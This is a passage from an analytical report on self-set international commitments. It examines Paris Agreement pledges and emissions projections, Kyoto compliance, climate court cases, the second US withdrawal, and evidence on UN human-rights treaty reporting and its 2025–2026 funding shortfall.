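The duty to submit a plan comes closest to a real obligation, though it also requires the least of governments. It is binding, a missing plan is easy to spot, and a body that the state does not control can record the failure. So far, that body has sent nothing stronger than letters and an invitation to talk.

The duty to pursue measures is also legally binding. Under the Court's account of due diligence, a government that passed no laws and funded no programmes would plainly be in breach. Experts and other governments can track what the state has done, but the experts are not allowed to say whether it was enough.

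Ambition scores lowest, although the Agreement's success depends on it most. A state that does not accept the Court's reading can argue that Article 4(3) is not binding at all. The article's content is clear at the extremes and vague in between, and none of the Agreement's bodies may judge whether a particular state has met it. Another party could object to a weak plan, but it could take the matter to the International Court of Justice only if both states had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. For now, national courts are the outside bodies most able to hold their governments to the standard, and some of their judges have begun to cite the opinion.

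## Nationally determined contributions: what states have done

The hypothetical State A met its pledge without changing anything. Whether real governments have done the same depends on what they would have emitted without the Paris Agreement. Most claims that the Agreement has succeeded or failed rest on disputed estimates of those emissions.

### Late plans and small cuts

Most governments filed late. Dunne (2025), in *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*, counted 13 new plans on the evening of the deadline, 10 February 2025, slightly fewer than the compliance committee's later figures imply. The countries that missed the deadline produced 83 percent of global emissions. In the previous round, only five countries had filed on time. By 18 November 2026, 21 months after the deadline, the total had reached 167, according to the COP 31 Presidency's *Draft text* (2026),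 a proposed decision that governments at the Antalya conference did not adopt. About 27 parties still owed a plan.

The UN climate secretariat estimates the combined effect of the plans each year. The November 2025 update of UNFCCC's *Nationally Determined Contributions Synthesis Report* (2025), based on plans from 113 parties, estimated that global emissions in 2035 would be about 12 percent below their 2019 level. A year later, with plans from 154 countries, the secretariat estimated a cut of 6 percent, according to Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). The cut would be 9 percent if governments also met their conditional targets, which usually depend on foreign money. The estimate fell partly because the secretariat no longer counted the United States, and partly because it had earlier had to guess what the missing plans would contain.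 All these estimates are far below the 60 percent cut needed for 1.5°C and the 37 percent needed to stay below 2°C.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a separate estimate, the Emissions Gap Report, which measures cuts from 2025 levels. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, and that full delivery of the plans would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent by 2035. UNEP no longer thinks warming can be kept below 1.5°C. The best remaining path, on which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and then declines, requires a 45 percent cut by 2035.

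According to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reproduces UNEP's summary, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes above that path even if governments met all their conditional targets. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

### Warming projections since 2015

Climate Action Tracker, a research group that assesses national climate policies, made warming projections in December 2015, when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. The table compares those projections with the ones in the group's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

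| Warming by 2100 if governments: | December 2015 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| continue their current policies | 3.6°C | 2.7°C |
| meet their near-term targets | 2.7°C | 2.6°C |

UNEP's latest projections are similar, at 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges, as ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) reported. Modellers have changed their methods since 2015, so a difference of a tenth of a degree means little. In UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), changes in method accounted for 0.1°C of a single year's apparent improvement. But the 0.9°C fall in the top row is too large for changes in method alone to explain.

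Existing policies lead to about as much warming as the 2015 pledges would have allowed. Near-term pledges have barely improved, although each new plan is supposed to go further than the last. Climate Action Tracker concludes that collective action has essentially stalled for five years. It projects 2.1°C of warming if governments also meet their binding long-term targets, and 1.9°C if they deliver everything they have announced, including net zero promises. Many of those targets fall due around 2050, when few of the politicians who set them will still be in office.

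Pledges and policies now lead to such similar projected temperatures partly because some pledges require nothing. The climate scientist Rogelj (2026) noted when UNEP published its latest figures that many countries need stronger policies to meet their targets, and that those on track have typically set targets much weaker than current trends. Russia, the classic case, promised to keep its 2030 emissions at least 30 percent below their 1990 level, but the collapse of Soviet industry had already cut them by more than that. When a country's target is above its projected emissions, Climate Action Tracker uses the projection instead, because using the target would mean assuming that the country will pollute more to match its pledge.

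A list of countries on track to comply would therefore include a good many State As.

### Choosing a fair baseline

UN officials give the Agreement much of the credit for the improved outlook. In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, Stiell (2026), the head of the UN climate secretariat, wrote that without UN-led cooperation the world would be heading for "well over" 4°C of warming, compared with about 2.6°C if governments carry out all current pledges. The draft decision in Antalya made a similar comparison but added the words "according to some projections".

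The size of the improvement depends a good deal on which projection it is measured from. In 2025 the secretariat stated that, before the Agreement, emissions had been on course to rise by 20 to 48 percent by 2035. According to a footnote, it took this range from the three highest of a set of standard scenarios. Those three assume little or no climate policy, but many governments had climate policies in 2015, and Climate Action Tracker expected those policies to lead to 3.6°C of warming. Measuring from 3.6°C removes at least 0.4°C of the improvement that Stiell describes.

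Stiell's comparison also uses the 2.6°C of warming expected under governments' pledges, but the effect depends on what governments do. Using the 2.7 or 2.8°C expected under current policies instead reduces the estimated effect slightly further.

Even 3.6°C is probably too high a baseline, because it holds policies at their 2015 level. Governments would have adopted some new measures anyway, to clean up city air or import less fuel. The largest complication is the falling price of renewable energy. German subsidies and Chinese factories were driving down the cost of solar panels well before 2015, and UNEP notes that solar and wind power have since grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Stiell himself points out that more than 90 percent of new renewable projects now produce electricity more cheaply than fossil fuels would. A government that builds a solar farm because it is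 the cheapest option would probably have built it without a pledge.

It is also hard to attribute the slowdown in emissions growth to the Agreement. Emissions grew by 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8 percent a year afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have reached about 64 billion tonnes in 2025, some 5 billion more than the actual figure. But the earlier rate includes the years when China was building heavy industry at a pace no country could have kept up indefinitely, so growth would have slowed even without the Agreement. The pandemic also held emissions down for a time. The Agreement therefore cannot be credited with all 5 billion tonnes.

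It would be just as wrong to subtract every tonne saved by cheap solar power from the Agreement's effect, because the Agreement may have caused some of the fall in prices. If almost every government announces that it will buy clean energy for decades, manufacturers have a reason to build bigger factories, which lower prices. Prices may then fall even in countries whose own pledges are worthless.

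A fair baseline would be a world with the same economic growth, pandemic and early progress in solar technology, but in which governments pursued their own interests without submitting plans to one another. Researchers cannot estimate this baseline by matching members with similar non-members, as Simmons and Hopkins did for the IMF, because almost every state joined the Paris Agreement.

*Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser and colleagues, 2024) examined about 1,500 policies in 41 countries and looked for sharp falls in emissions that other trends could not explain. It found 63 cases in which policy had brought about a large reduction, but most of the policies examined did not produce a fall that large. The study did not test how many governments had adopted their policies because of the Paris Agreement.

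On this evidence, the Agreement has probably reduced expected warming somewhat, but by much less than the 1.4°C or more implied by comparing today's pledges with 4°C of warming. Any precise estimate depends on the choice of baseline.

### Do people keep promises they write for themselves?

Laboratory experiments avoid the baseline problem because researchers can run the same game with and without a review. In *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) had volunteers play in groups for real money. Contributions to a common fund helped everyone in the group but cost the contributor. Players proposed a group target, pledged their own contributions and then decided how much to pay. Players in some groups also reviewed one another. The prospect of a review led people to propose higher targets and pledge more, but had little effect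 on how much they paid.

If governments behaved the same way, review would mainly widen the gap between promises and actions. But unlike students playing anonymously for an hour, a government has voters, courts and ministries, some of which may want it to keep its promise.

Climate policy experts are less pessimistic about the most ambitious pledges. Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg surveyed 829 people with experience of climate diplomacy or science for *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy* (2022). Respondents judged that the countries with the most ambitious pledges were also the most likely to keep them, with Europe well ahead. This suggests that governments with capable institutions promise more because they expect to deliver, which is the selection effect that von Stein described. However, the survey measures reputations, and experts may trust European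 pledges partly because they approve of them.

Voters could punish a government for breaking its pledge. Tingley and Tomz (2022), in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements*, tested this on national samples of Americans. They described situations in which a country had or had not honoured its Paris commitments, and varied whether foreign governments criticised it. Criticism from abroad increased support for compliance. It was most effective against a country that had partly complied, and less effective against one that had done nothing or had fully honoured its commitment. A government could weaken the effect by defending itself. Democrats were more receptive to the criticism than Republicans. Criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from others.

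State B, which narrowly missed its pledge, is therefore easier to shame than State A. A government that cares about foreign criticism has reason to pledge little.

Shallow pledges may nevertheless keep more countries in an agreement. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad, 2023) models negotiations in which each country proposes only its own contribution and all must then accept the package. Each country gives the others' interests some weight because they could reject the package, but less than it would if they negotiated all the contributions together. Pledges are therefore smaller, but staying in the agreement also costs less, so more countries do.

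A much simplified calculation shows how this can work. Suppose that all states benefit equally from each unit of emissions that any state cuts, and that the cost of cutting rises with the square of the amount cut. A state acting alone cuts 1 unit. In an agreement with *n* members, if each member gives every other member's interests a weight of *w* relative to its own, each cuts 1 + *w*(*n* − 1) units. A member that leaves goes back to cutting 1 unit, and the others cut slightly less because they no longer take its interests into account. On these assumptions, a member gains by leaving once *w*(*n* − 1) is greater than 2.

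| In a world of 30 states | Joint bargaining (*w* = 1) | Self-written pledges (*w* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut by each member of a three-state agreement | 3 | 1.2 |
| Largest agreement that holds together | 3 states | 21 states |
| Cut by each member of that agreement | 3 | 3 |
| Total cut by all 30 states | 36 | 72 |

With the same members, self-written pledges are weaker, but the agreement can gain enough members to have a larger total effect. Different cost assumptions would change the totals. More importantly, the calculation holds only if members do what they pledged, and Barrett and Dannenberg's players did not.

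### Kyoto's binding targets

In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, governments jointly negotiated binding limits on the average emissions of a group of developed countries from 2008 to 2012. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus a penalty of 30 percent of the excess.

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period*, found that all 36 countries that took part fully had met their obligations on paper. Nine had emitted more than their limits and covered the difference with credits from elsewhere. But the group as a whole emitted far less than its target allowed, mainly because emissions in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed in the 1990s, before any country signed the protocol.

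Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto Protocol*, used the records of countries without targets to build a comparison for countries with them, and estimated that the Protocol had reduced emissions by about 7 percent. Its binding targets apparently changed behaviour, but only among the countries that accepted them and stayed in the Protocol. Maamoun's method cannot be used for the Paris Agreement because every member has a plan.

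The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. Canada ratified it, promising to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, and then let them rise far above that level. In December 2011 its environment minister announced that Canada would leave, and said staying would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on credits. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the target period ended, so Canada never faced the penalty. Daniel Turp, a law professor, challenged the decision in Canada's Federal Court, which ruled that the government had the power to withdraw.

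Downs and colleagues would expect this. The penalty gave Canada a reason to leave but was too weak to stop it from leaving.

### From a pledge to a court order

A government that breaks its climate pledges may find it harder to avoid the consequences in national courts, which can order ministers to act. Several courts have used a state's own pledge, or the Paris temperature goal, to decide what to order. They seldom enforce the Paris Agreement directly. Claimants usually base their claims on a right or duty in domestic law or the European Convention on Human Rights, and use the climate treaties to show what that right or duty requires.

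The first major success came in the Netherlands, where the environmental foundation Urgenda sued the state. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. It derived the duty to act from the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The figure came from a range that climate scientists had set out for developed countries in 2007 and governments had repeatedly endorsed at UN conferences. The court also faulted the state for dropping an earlier 30 percent target without being able to explain why a lower one had become acceptable. Dutch emissions in 2020 were slightly more than 25 percent below 1990 levels, partly because of the pandemic.

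Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned differently in 2021. The German constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life but does not mention a temperature. The judges held that parliament had defined what this duty requires by writing the Paris goal into its climate statute. They accepted the statute's 2030 target but ruled that parliament had to plan for the years after it, so that younger people would not later face drastic restrictions. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target from 55 to 65 percent and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. Because the change followed the ruling so closely, it is one of the clearest effects that can be traced to the Paris goal.

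In August 2024 South Korea's Constitutional Court likewise accepted the government's 2030 target, a cut of 40 percent from 2018 levels, but found it unconstitutional that the climate statute set no targets for 2031 to 2049. Judges in both countries were more willing to require a complete plan than to rule that a chosen target was too low.

In its 2020 plan, Brazil's government kept its earlier pledge to cut emissions to 43 percent below 2005 levels by 2030, but raised its estimate of what the country had emitted in 2005. This allowed Brazil to emit several hundred million tonnes more each year under the same percentage. Six young Brazilians sued, arguing that each plan had to be a progression beyond the last. A new government restored the original level of ambition in 2023.

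The Agreement gives claimants much less where it has no basis in domestic law. In 2023 the Court of Appeal in London considered whether Britain could help finance a gas project in Mozambique. It held that ministers needed only a "tenable" view that the decision was consistent with the Paris Agreement, which Parliament had not made part of domestic law. That test is not much stricter than the good-faith review that trade panels apply to security claims.

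In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights strengthened the legal position of claimants in Europe by ruling against Switzerland in a case brought by an association of older women. The court held that the right to private and family life requires a state to adopt and apply rules capable of limiting the effects of climate change, with targets and a timetable for reaching them.

The Hague District Court applied this reasoning to Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, on 28 January 2026. Greenpeace Netherlands had argued that the state was failing to protect the islanders from heat and rising seas. The judges agreed, and also found that the government had discriminated against the islanders by doing less for them than for people in the European Netherlands. They treated the UN climate agreements as evidence of what the state owed its residents. They ordered the state to put binding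 emission targets for the whole economy into law within 18 months, and to prepare and carry out a plan to adapt the island to climate change.

The ruling comes from a court of first instance, so it carries less authority than the Urgenda judgment. The 18 months run until July 2027, and it is too early to say whether the order has changed Dutch emissions. But the judges told an individual state that its climate policy is inadequate, which no institution under the Paris Agreement may do.

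The number of such cases is still growing. A photograph in Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* shows supporters of Canada's first federal youth climate trial rallying in Vancouver on 26 October 2026. The claimants are suing the Canadian government, which left the Kyoto Protocol before anyone could penalise it.

### The United States leaves twice

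The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026, the day before the Bonaire judgment. President Trump had announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, but a party cannot give notice until it has been bound for three years, and must then wait another year, so the exit took effect on 4 November 2020. The United States rejoined on 19 February 2021 under President Biden. Trump ordered the second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and the government gave notice a week later. In January 2026 the administration announced that it would also leave the parent convention, the UNFCCC.

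Both withdrawals were lawful under the Agreement, which imposes no penalty for leaving. The outgoing Biden administration had filed a new plan in December 2024, promising to cut emissions by 61 to 66 percent from 2005 levels by 2035. The plan was among the few filed on time, but thirteen months later it was no longer binding. In July 2026, according to the UNFCCC, the compliance committee was concerned that the public registry still labelled some plans "active" although the countries that wrote them were outside the Agreement.

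UNEP estimates that the American reversal will add about 0.1°C to warming by 2100, and Climate Action Tracker puts the effect of removing the American targets at 0.06 to 0.07°C. Both figures measure how projections change when analysts remove a pledge. UNEP's projection under current policies stayed at 2.8°C from one year to the next because it never depended on the United States keeping its pledge. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, a far larger increase than any other country's. But ABC News reports that UNEP attributed the rise to growing demand for electricity and a revival of coal power, and the United States was still a party to the Paris Agreement throughout that year.

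No other government had followed by July 2026, when the Agreement had 194 parties, one fewer than before. Harstad's model offers one explanation, since a government that can choose its own target has little to gain by leaving. This also means that governments that dislike the Agreement can stay in it while giving up almost nothing.

American courts have not enforced the country's Paris target. Federal judges dismissed the best-known youth climate case, *Juliana v. United States*, before trial, and Congress never passed a statute that would let claimants enforce the target. The Dutch and German governments could also leave the Agreement with a year's notice, but their courts would still have a constitution or a human-rights convention to apply.

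## Human-rights treaties: states reporting on themselves

A state that joins a UN human-rights treaty reports on its own performance, though it does not choose its own target as it would under the Paris Agreement. Under the Convention against Torture, for example, the government that runs a country's prisons also writes the official description of them. Nine core treaties work this way, and every country has joined at least one of them.

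### From a state's report to a committee's recommendations

The parties to each treaty elect a treaty body of up to 23 independent experts, who serve four-year terms without salary. *The Proof is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2020) describes a reporting cycle that is much the same under every treaty.

The process begins when the government submits its report. The Convention against Torture requires one within a year of joining and another at least every four years. Other treaties set intervals of two to five years. The report describes the state's laws and what its officials have done to carry out the treaty, ideally with figures.

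Local groups and international organisations such as Amnesty International send the committee their own accounts, known as shadow reports. Many countries have a national human rights institution, a public body that should be independent of the government, and several of these also submit reports.

The committee also sends the government a list of issues, which are the questions it wants to discuss. Under a newer, simplified procedure, the committee sends the list first, and the government's answers count as its report. This saves work and leaves the government less freedom to choose what to discuss.

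A delegation then usually meets the committee in Geneva for two or three public sessions of three hours each. One member, the country rapporteur, points out missing information, domestic laws that conflict with the treaty, and earlier recommendations the state has not acted on. At Uruguay's second review under the torture convention, in 1996, the rapporteur called a two-year sentence for abuse of authority "insufficient". Another member asked the delegation to comment on a defence of obeying orders, which contradicted the convention.

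Afterwards the committee publishes its concluding observations, which set out the progress and shortcomings it sees and the reforms it recommends. In the 1980s, and until the Cold War ended, committee members from the Soviet bloc blocked such assessments, arguing that judging an individual state interfered in its internal affairs.

Some committees ask states for a progress report on urgent recommendations, though the Committee on the Rights of the Child has stopped because it lacks the resources. Otherwise, committees don't follow up until the state's next report.

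The state is legally bound to obey the treaty's substantive rules and submit its reports on time. It does not have to send a delegation to Geneva, and most lawyers agree that the concluding observations are not binding, although domestic and regional courts sometimes cite them.

The treaty bodies can nevertheless make criticisms that the Paris Agreement's expert reviewers may not. *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Creamer and Simmons 2019) cites a 2006 case in which the Committee against Torture told the United States that its definition of torture was too narrow. The United States had ratified the convention with an "understanding" that limited mental torture to "prolonged mental harm". The committee replied that acts causing severe mental suffering count as torture however long the suffering lasts. The United States could disagree with this interpretation, but could not keep it out of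 the public record.

### Progressive realisation and the minimum core

One of the treaties, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, also lets a state set its own pace. It covers rights such as housing, health care and education, which many governments cannot afford to provide in full straight away. Article 2(1) therefore requires each party to "take steps", using "the maximum of its available resources", towards "achieving progressively the full realization" of these rights. Lawyers call this progressive realisation.

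The article sets no deadline or rate of progress. A government that built ten houses a year for a million homeless people could say it was taking steps. On that reading, the duty would be legally binding, but almost any activity would satisfy it.

The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which supervises the Covenant, rejected that reading in its General Comment 3 of 1990. It held that some duties apply at once. A state must guarantee the rights without discrimination from the start, and within a reasonably short time it must begin taking steps that are "deliberate, concrete and targeted". It must then move as quickly and effectively as it can, and it must fully justify any deliberate backward step.

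The general comment also introduced the minimum core, a basic level of each right that every state must provide. If a significant number of people in a country lack essential food, primary health care, basic shelter or the most basic education, the committee presumes that the state is in breach. The state can rebut this presumption only by showing that it has made every effort to use all its resources to meet these minimum needs first.

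This shifts the burden of proof to the government. In two equally poor countries, a tenth of the children might never attend primary school. One government has spent most of its education budget on a new university in the capital, and the other has spent everything it could on village schools. The committee would presume that both are in breach, but only the second government could rebut that presumption.

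The committee took a similar position on means. Article 2(1) requires states to use "all appropriate means", and the committee accepts in its general comment that each state chooses its own. But the state must explain why it considers them appropriate, and the committee claims the final say on whether they are. Ukraine's promise under the AI convention to take "other appropriate measures" uses the same adjective.

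A government can object that the Covenant never mentions a minimum core, and that a general comment does not bind it. The committee said it had drawn the idea from more than a decade of examining states' reports. That experience is a reason to take the idea seriously, but it does not make it law. The minimum is also hard to define. South Africa's constitution has a clause much like Article 2(1), and in the *Grootboom* case of 2000 the country's Constitutional Court heard a claim from evicted people who were living on a sports field. The judges declined to define a minimum core for housing because needs vary so much and they lacked the necessary information. Instead they asked whether the government's housing programme was reasonable, and ruled that it was not, because it did nothing for people in desperate need.

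The South African test resembles due diligence, and the committee's is closer to a duty of result that allows poverty as an excuse. A government can fail either test even though it sets its own pace. Both tests work only if someone other than the government can judge that pace.

### Did ratification make things worse?

The first large statistical studies of human-rights treaties were discouraging. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway examined 166 countries over nearly forty years, using measures of genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified treaties generally had better records than those that had not. But after allowing for differences such as wealth and democracy, Hathaway found that ratification was often associated with worse practices than expected. She argued that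 governments win praise for joining a treaty but face few consequences for breaking it, because monitoring is weak. The praise may then relieve some of the pressure for real change.

Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui reached a similar conclusion in 2005, using records of government repression from 1976 to 1999. They found that ratification brought no systematic improvement and sometimes preceded worse abuse, a pattern they called a "paradox of empty promises". They also found that governments behaved better where their citizens had more links to international non-governmental organisations, so treaties might still help indirectly by giving such groups a standard to cite.

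A negative association does not prove that treaties do harm. A government may ratify a treaty because foreign critics are already attacking its abuses, in which case the abuse leads to the ratification. This is the selection problem from the IMF studies, except that here it would make a treaty look worse than it is.

The measurements may also mislead. Most researchers rely on scores that coders derive from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), Christopher Fariss argued that the people who write those reports now look harder for abuse, have better sources, and count more kinds of conduct as abuse than they once did. The following invented figures show how these changes could hide an improvement.

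| | 1985 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cases of torture | 100 | 80 |
| Share that monitors detect | 30% | 60% |
| Cases in the record | 30 | 48 |

Torture has fallen by a fifth, but recorded torture has risen by 60 percent. If the country joined the torture convention in 1995, a simple comparison of the records before and after that year would make it look as if the treaty had increased torture.

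Fariss could not observe the detection rate, so he combined the annual scores with separate records of genocides, mass killings and executions, which researchers revise as new evidence appears. In his statistical model, he assumed that the standard behind those records stayed constant but allowed the standard behind the annual reports to change. The resulting scores showed an improvement since the 1980s, and using them changed the association between ratifying the torture convention and respecting human rights from negative to positive.

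The upward trend depends heavily on that assumption. In 2018 David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov replaced all of Fariss's data on lesser abuses, including torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers, and the model produced the same trend. The trend therefore came from the records of mass killing. When they relaxed the assumption and used the real data, the trend disappeared. It is quite possible that governments now kill fewer people but torture about as many as before.

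Fariss's work makes it hard to argue that ratifying human-rights treaties increases abuse. It is weaker evidence that ratification reduces abuse, because that finding depends on a disputed way of measuring it.

### Counting reviews instead of ratifications

All these studies treat joining a treaty as the event that matters. But a state joins only once and may appear before the treaty's committee many times, so Creamer and Simmons studied the reviews. They collected data on 154 parties to the torture convention from 1988 to 2014, 53 of which had completed at least three full cycles of reporting and review.

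Measuring the effect of review requires a method that can handle influence in both directions. A state's record may affect whether it reports, the review may affect its later record, and that record may affect whether it reports again. An ordinary comparison removes part of the review's effect if it holds the record constant at each stage, but if it ignores the record, it confuses the causes of reporting with its consequences.

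Creamer and Simmons first estimated how likely each state was to undergo a review in each year, using factors such as its wealth, population, political system, existing human-rights record, treaty commitments and past reviews. They then gave more weight to states whose history of reviews was unlikely for a state of their kind. In a simplified version, if eight out of ten similar states undergo a review, each of the eight counts as 1.25 states and each of the other two counts as 5, so each group represents all ten.

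They measured outcomes with Fariss's scores, where zero is the average across all countries and years and one unit is one standard deviation. A single review had an estimated effect of 0.150 units two years later, barely distinguishable from zero. Each additional review in a state's history raised its score by about 0.235 units. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when President Kirchner was purging the military and police leadership, and Ukraine's rose by 0.185 after the Orange Revolution.

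Some evidence counts against the objection that governments which already mean to improve are more willing to report. States that never reported started with better average scores than those that did, but the states with repeated reviews later overtook them. Autocracies are about as likely to report as democracies, though their reports admit much less. New democracies, where one would expect the most reformers, are less likely to report than other states, perhaps because local groups there are ready to use whatever a report reveals.

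Unmeasured differences between reviewed and unreviewed states could still account for the result. Creamer and Simmons calculated that their estimate stays significant at the 5 percent level until such a difference reaches about 0.1 units. That is not a wide margin, since Ukraine's score moved by almost twice as much in one year. War could easily produce a difference of this size, because a government fighting a civil war is likely to abuse prisoners and unlikely to send a report. Somalia's first report, for example, was 26 years overdue at the end of 2017. The model includes no direct measure of armed conflict, although a state's previous score would capture some of the effects of conflict.

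The dispute over Fariss's scores also matters for this result. The model allows for a general trend over time, so an artificial improvement shared by all countries would not produce the result by itself. But if the scores mostly reflect killings, they may be a poor measure of torture, the convention's subject.

Creamer and Simmons (2018) applied a similar approach to CEDAW, the women's convention, in *The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women's Rights*, and again found that reporting had a significant positive effect. They read and coded all 621 reports that states submitted between 1982 and 2014, according to *Assessing International Progress on Women's Rights*, a University of Pennsylvania summary. Finding a similar effect under a second treaty makes the result more credible, but the same two researchers did both studies, so any weakness in their approach could affect both.

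Repeated review probably brings a modest improvement. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that ratification alone does so, because studies of repeated review compare parties with one another and look closely at why some of them report. The evidence that a first review has any effect is weak.

### How a recommendation reaches parliament

In their 2020 article, Creamer and Simmons propose four ways a committee's review in Geneva could change how a government acts at home. Officials may absorb the committee's standards through repeated contact with it. They may also learn to collect data and find their own failures. Courts may draw on the committee's views as they develop the law. Finally, people within the country may use the review to press their government, and this route has the most evidence behind it.

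Shadow reports are the clearest sign of this. The Committee against Torture typically receives more than five for each state report, and local groups sent more than international groups in most years from 2007 to 2014. The women's committee received 1,026 for 182 state reports in the same period, about a third of them from domestic groups. These reports can change what a committee concludes. When Ecuador reported on torture in 2009, a local foundation for victims of violence described ill-treatment in detention that did not match the government's account, and the committee noted the discrepancy in its concluding observations.

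Newspapers also cover the reviews. Creamer and Simmons searched the three largest papers in each of 15 Latin American countries and found that coverage of the torture convention jumped in the year of a review and stayed higher the year after. The Venezuelan press had almost ignored the committee until it reviewed the country in 2014, when 25 articles appeared.

Some countries later put the recommendations into law, though it can take years. In May 2009 the committee told Chile to bring its legal definition of torture into line with the convention, a point that Chilean groups had raised. In September President Bachelet presented a bill that cited the recommendation, but the lower house never passed it. Ten deputies tried again in 2014, and the law passed in 2016. Senators removed an article that would have ruled out amnesties, pardons and statutes of limitations for torture.

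Argentina was slower to begin. The committee recommended in 2004 that it set up a national body to inspect prisons, but the legislature did not do so for eight years. After a UN subcommittee on torture prevention visited in 2012, one senator urged colleagues to pass the bill creating the body quickly because the UN's representatives "will come again". Congress approved it that November.

These cases show that politicians use the committee's recommendations, but not that the recommendations caused the reforms. Creamer and Simmons acknowledge this, and their 2020 article includes no causal tests of the four routes. They chose Latin America because it has fairly democratic institutions, active civic groups and a reasonably free press, so the evidence from there shows what reporting can do in favourable conditions.

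A new law may not change much in practice either. Mexican legislators cited the women's convention and its committee more often than legislators elsewhere in the region. Yet discrimination and violence against women were still a problem twenty years after Mexico ratified the convention.

### What reporting needs in order to work

If this account is right, even an evasive self-report does some good, as long as people in the country can contradict it and use the committee's reply. Newspapers, opposition politicians and civic groups did this in Chile and Argentina. In a stable autocracy, the risk of repression usually outweighs anything such people could gain. Creamer and Simmons do not expect reporting to end the worst abuses, and they note that nobody has managed to force a meaningful conversation on a state that refuses one.

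Information that a committee can check against a government's own report also tends to be scarce where the committee needs it most. Local groups write more shadow reports when a government tortures fairly often, but they are much more reluctant to write them when it tortures systematically. International organisations then have to supply most of this information, from further away and often without access to the prisons.

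The committee must also review each state repeatedly, but it does so less and less often, partly because states report late. By the end of 2017, 25 of the 162 parties to the torture convention had never submitted a first report, and another 37 had at least one later report overdue. Geneva Academy's *Treaty Bodies, States and NGOs Discuss the Last Report* (2020) quotes UN figures showing that, across the whole treaty body system, fewer than 20 percent of states were up to date and 569 reports were overdue. Another 183 reports had arrived and were awaiting review, which would take about 70 weeks. The overdue reports would have added some 219 weeks if they had all come in. The committees therefore depend on some states reporting late, because they could not handle the workload if every state reported on time.

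Since then the UN has run short of cash. ISHR, a Geneva organisation that supports human rights defenders, reported at the time that six committees each had to cancel one of their three annual sessions in 2025, which postponed at least 35 reviews. The next year the UN cancelled about 40 percent of the committees' scheduled meeting time, postponing 51 reviews of states and decisions on more than 100 individual complaints, according to ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026).

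| Committee | Effect of the shortage, as its chair described it in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human Rights Committee | No meeting for one whole session, for the second year running |
| Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | One session down from four weeks to two and a half |
| Discrimination against Women | Loss of over a third of meeting time; 8 reviews held and 31 reports waiting |
| Rights of the Child | Loss of one session in three; reviews down to 15, from 24 in 2024 |

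At 8 reviews a year, the women's committee would need nearly four years to clear its 31 waiting reports, even if no state sent another. It already had 33 waiting in May 2025, when only ten states were overdue with their periodic reports, according to UN figures in *Beyond the UN's walls* by the women's rights organisation IWRAW Asia Pacific. Most of the delay under this treaty now comes from the committee. IWRAW adds that when reviews are delayed, local groups have to cover a longer period in each shadow report, which makes their work harder.

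Visits have also declined. The UN's torture-prevention subcommittee, whose visit to Argentina helped to get a law passed, made only four visits in 2025, although 96 states have accepted them, according to Child Rights Connect's *38th Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of Human Rights Treaty Bodies*. Committees can move some paperwork online, but they have to inspect prisons in person.

Across the system, the backlog would now take almost four years to clear, up from two years in 2023, and the gap between a state's reviews could reach 14 years. At that rate, a state would face two reviews in 28 years instead of the seven it would face on a four-year cycle. Few legislators would hurry to pass a bill before a review that is 14 years away. Creamer and Simmons found a clear effect only from repeated reviews, so cutting their number this much threatens the part of the process that seems to work.

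Governments have done little about it so far. Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026) reports that the General Assembly changed a longstanding rule in June 2026 to ease the cash shortage, but that severe funding problems remain. In November the Assembly's human-rights committee was preparing to adopt a resolution on the treaty bodies. ISHR reports that the draft repeated commitments governments had made two years earlier and added no new measures.

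## The Council of Europe AI convention: choosing how to regulate companies

The UN human-rights committees can tell a government that the means it has chosen are inadequate. The Council of Europe's AI convention also relies on states to report on themselves, but it has no expert committee to respond to their reports. It lets each state choose between two kinds of duty when it regulates companies.

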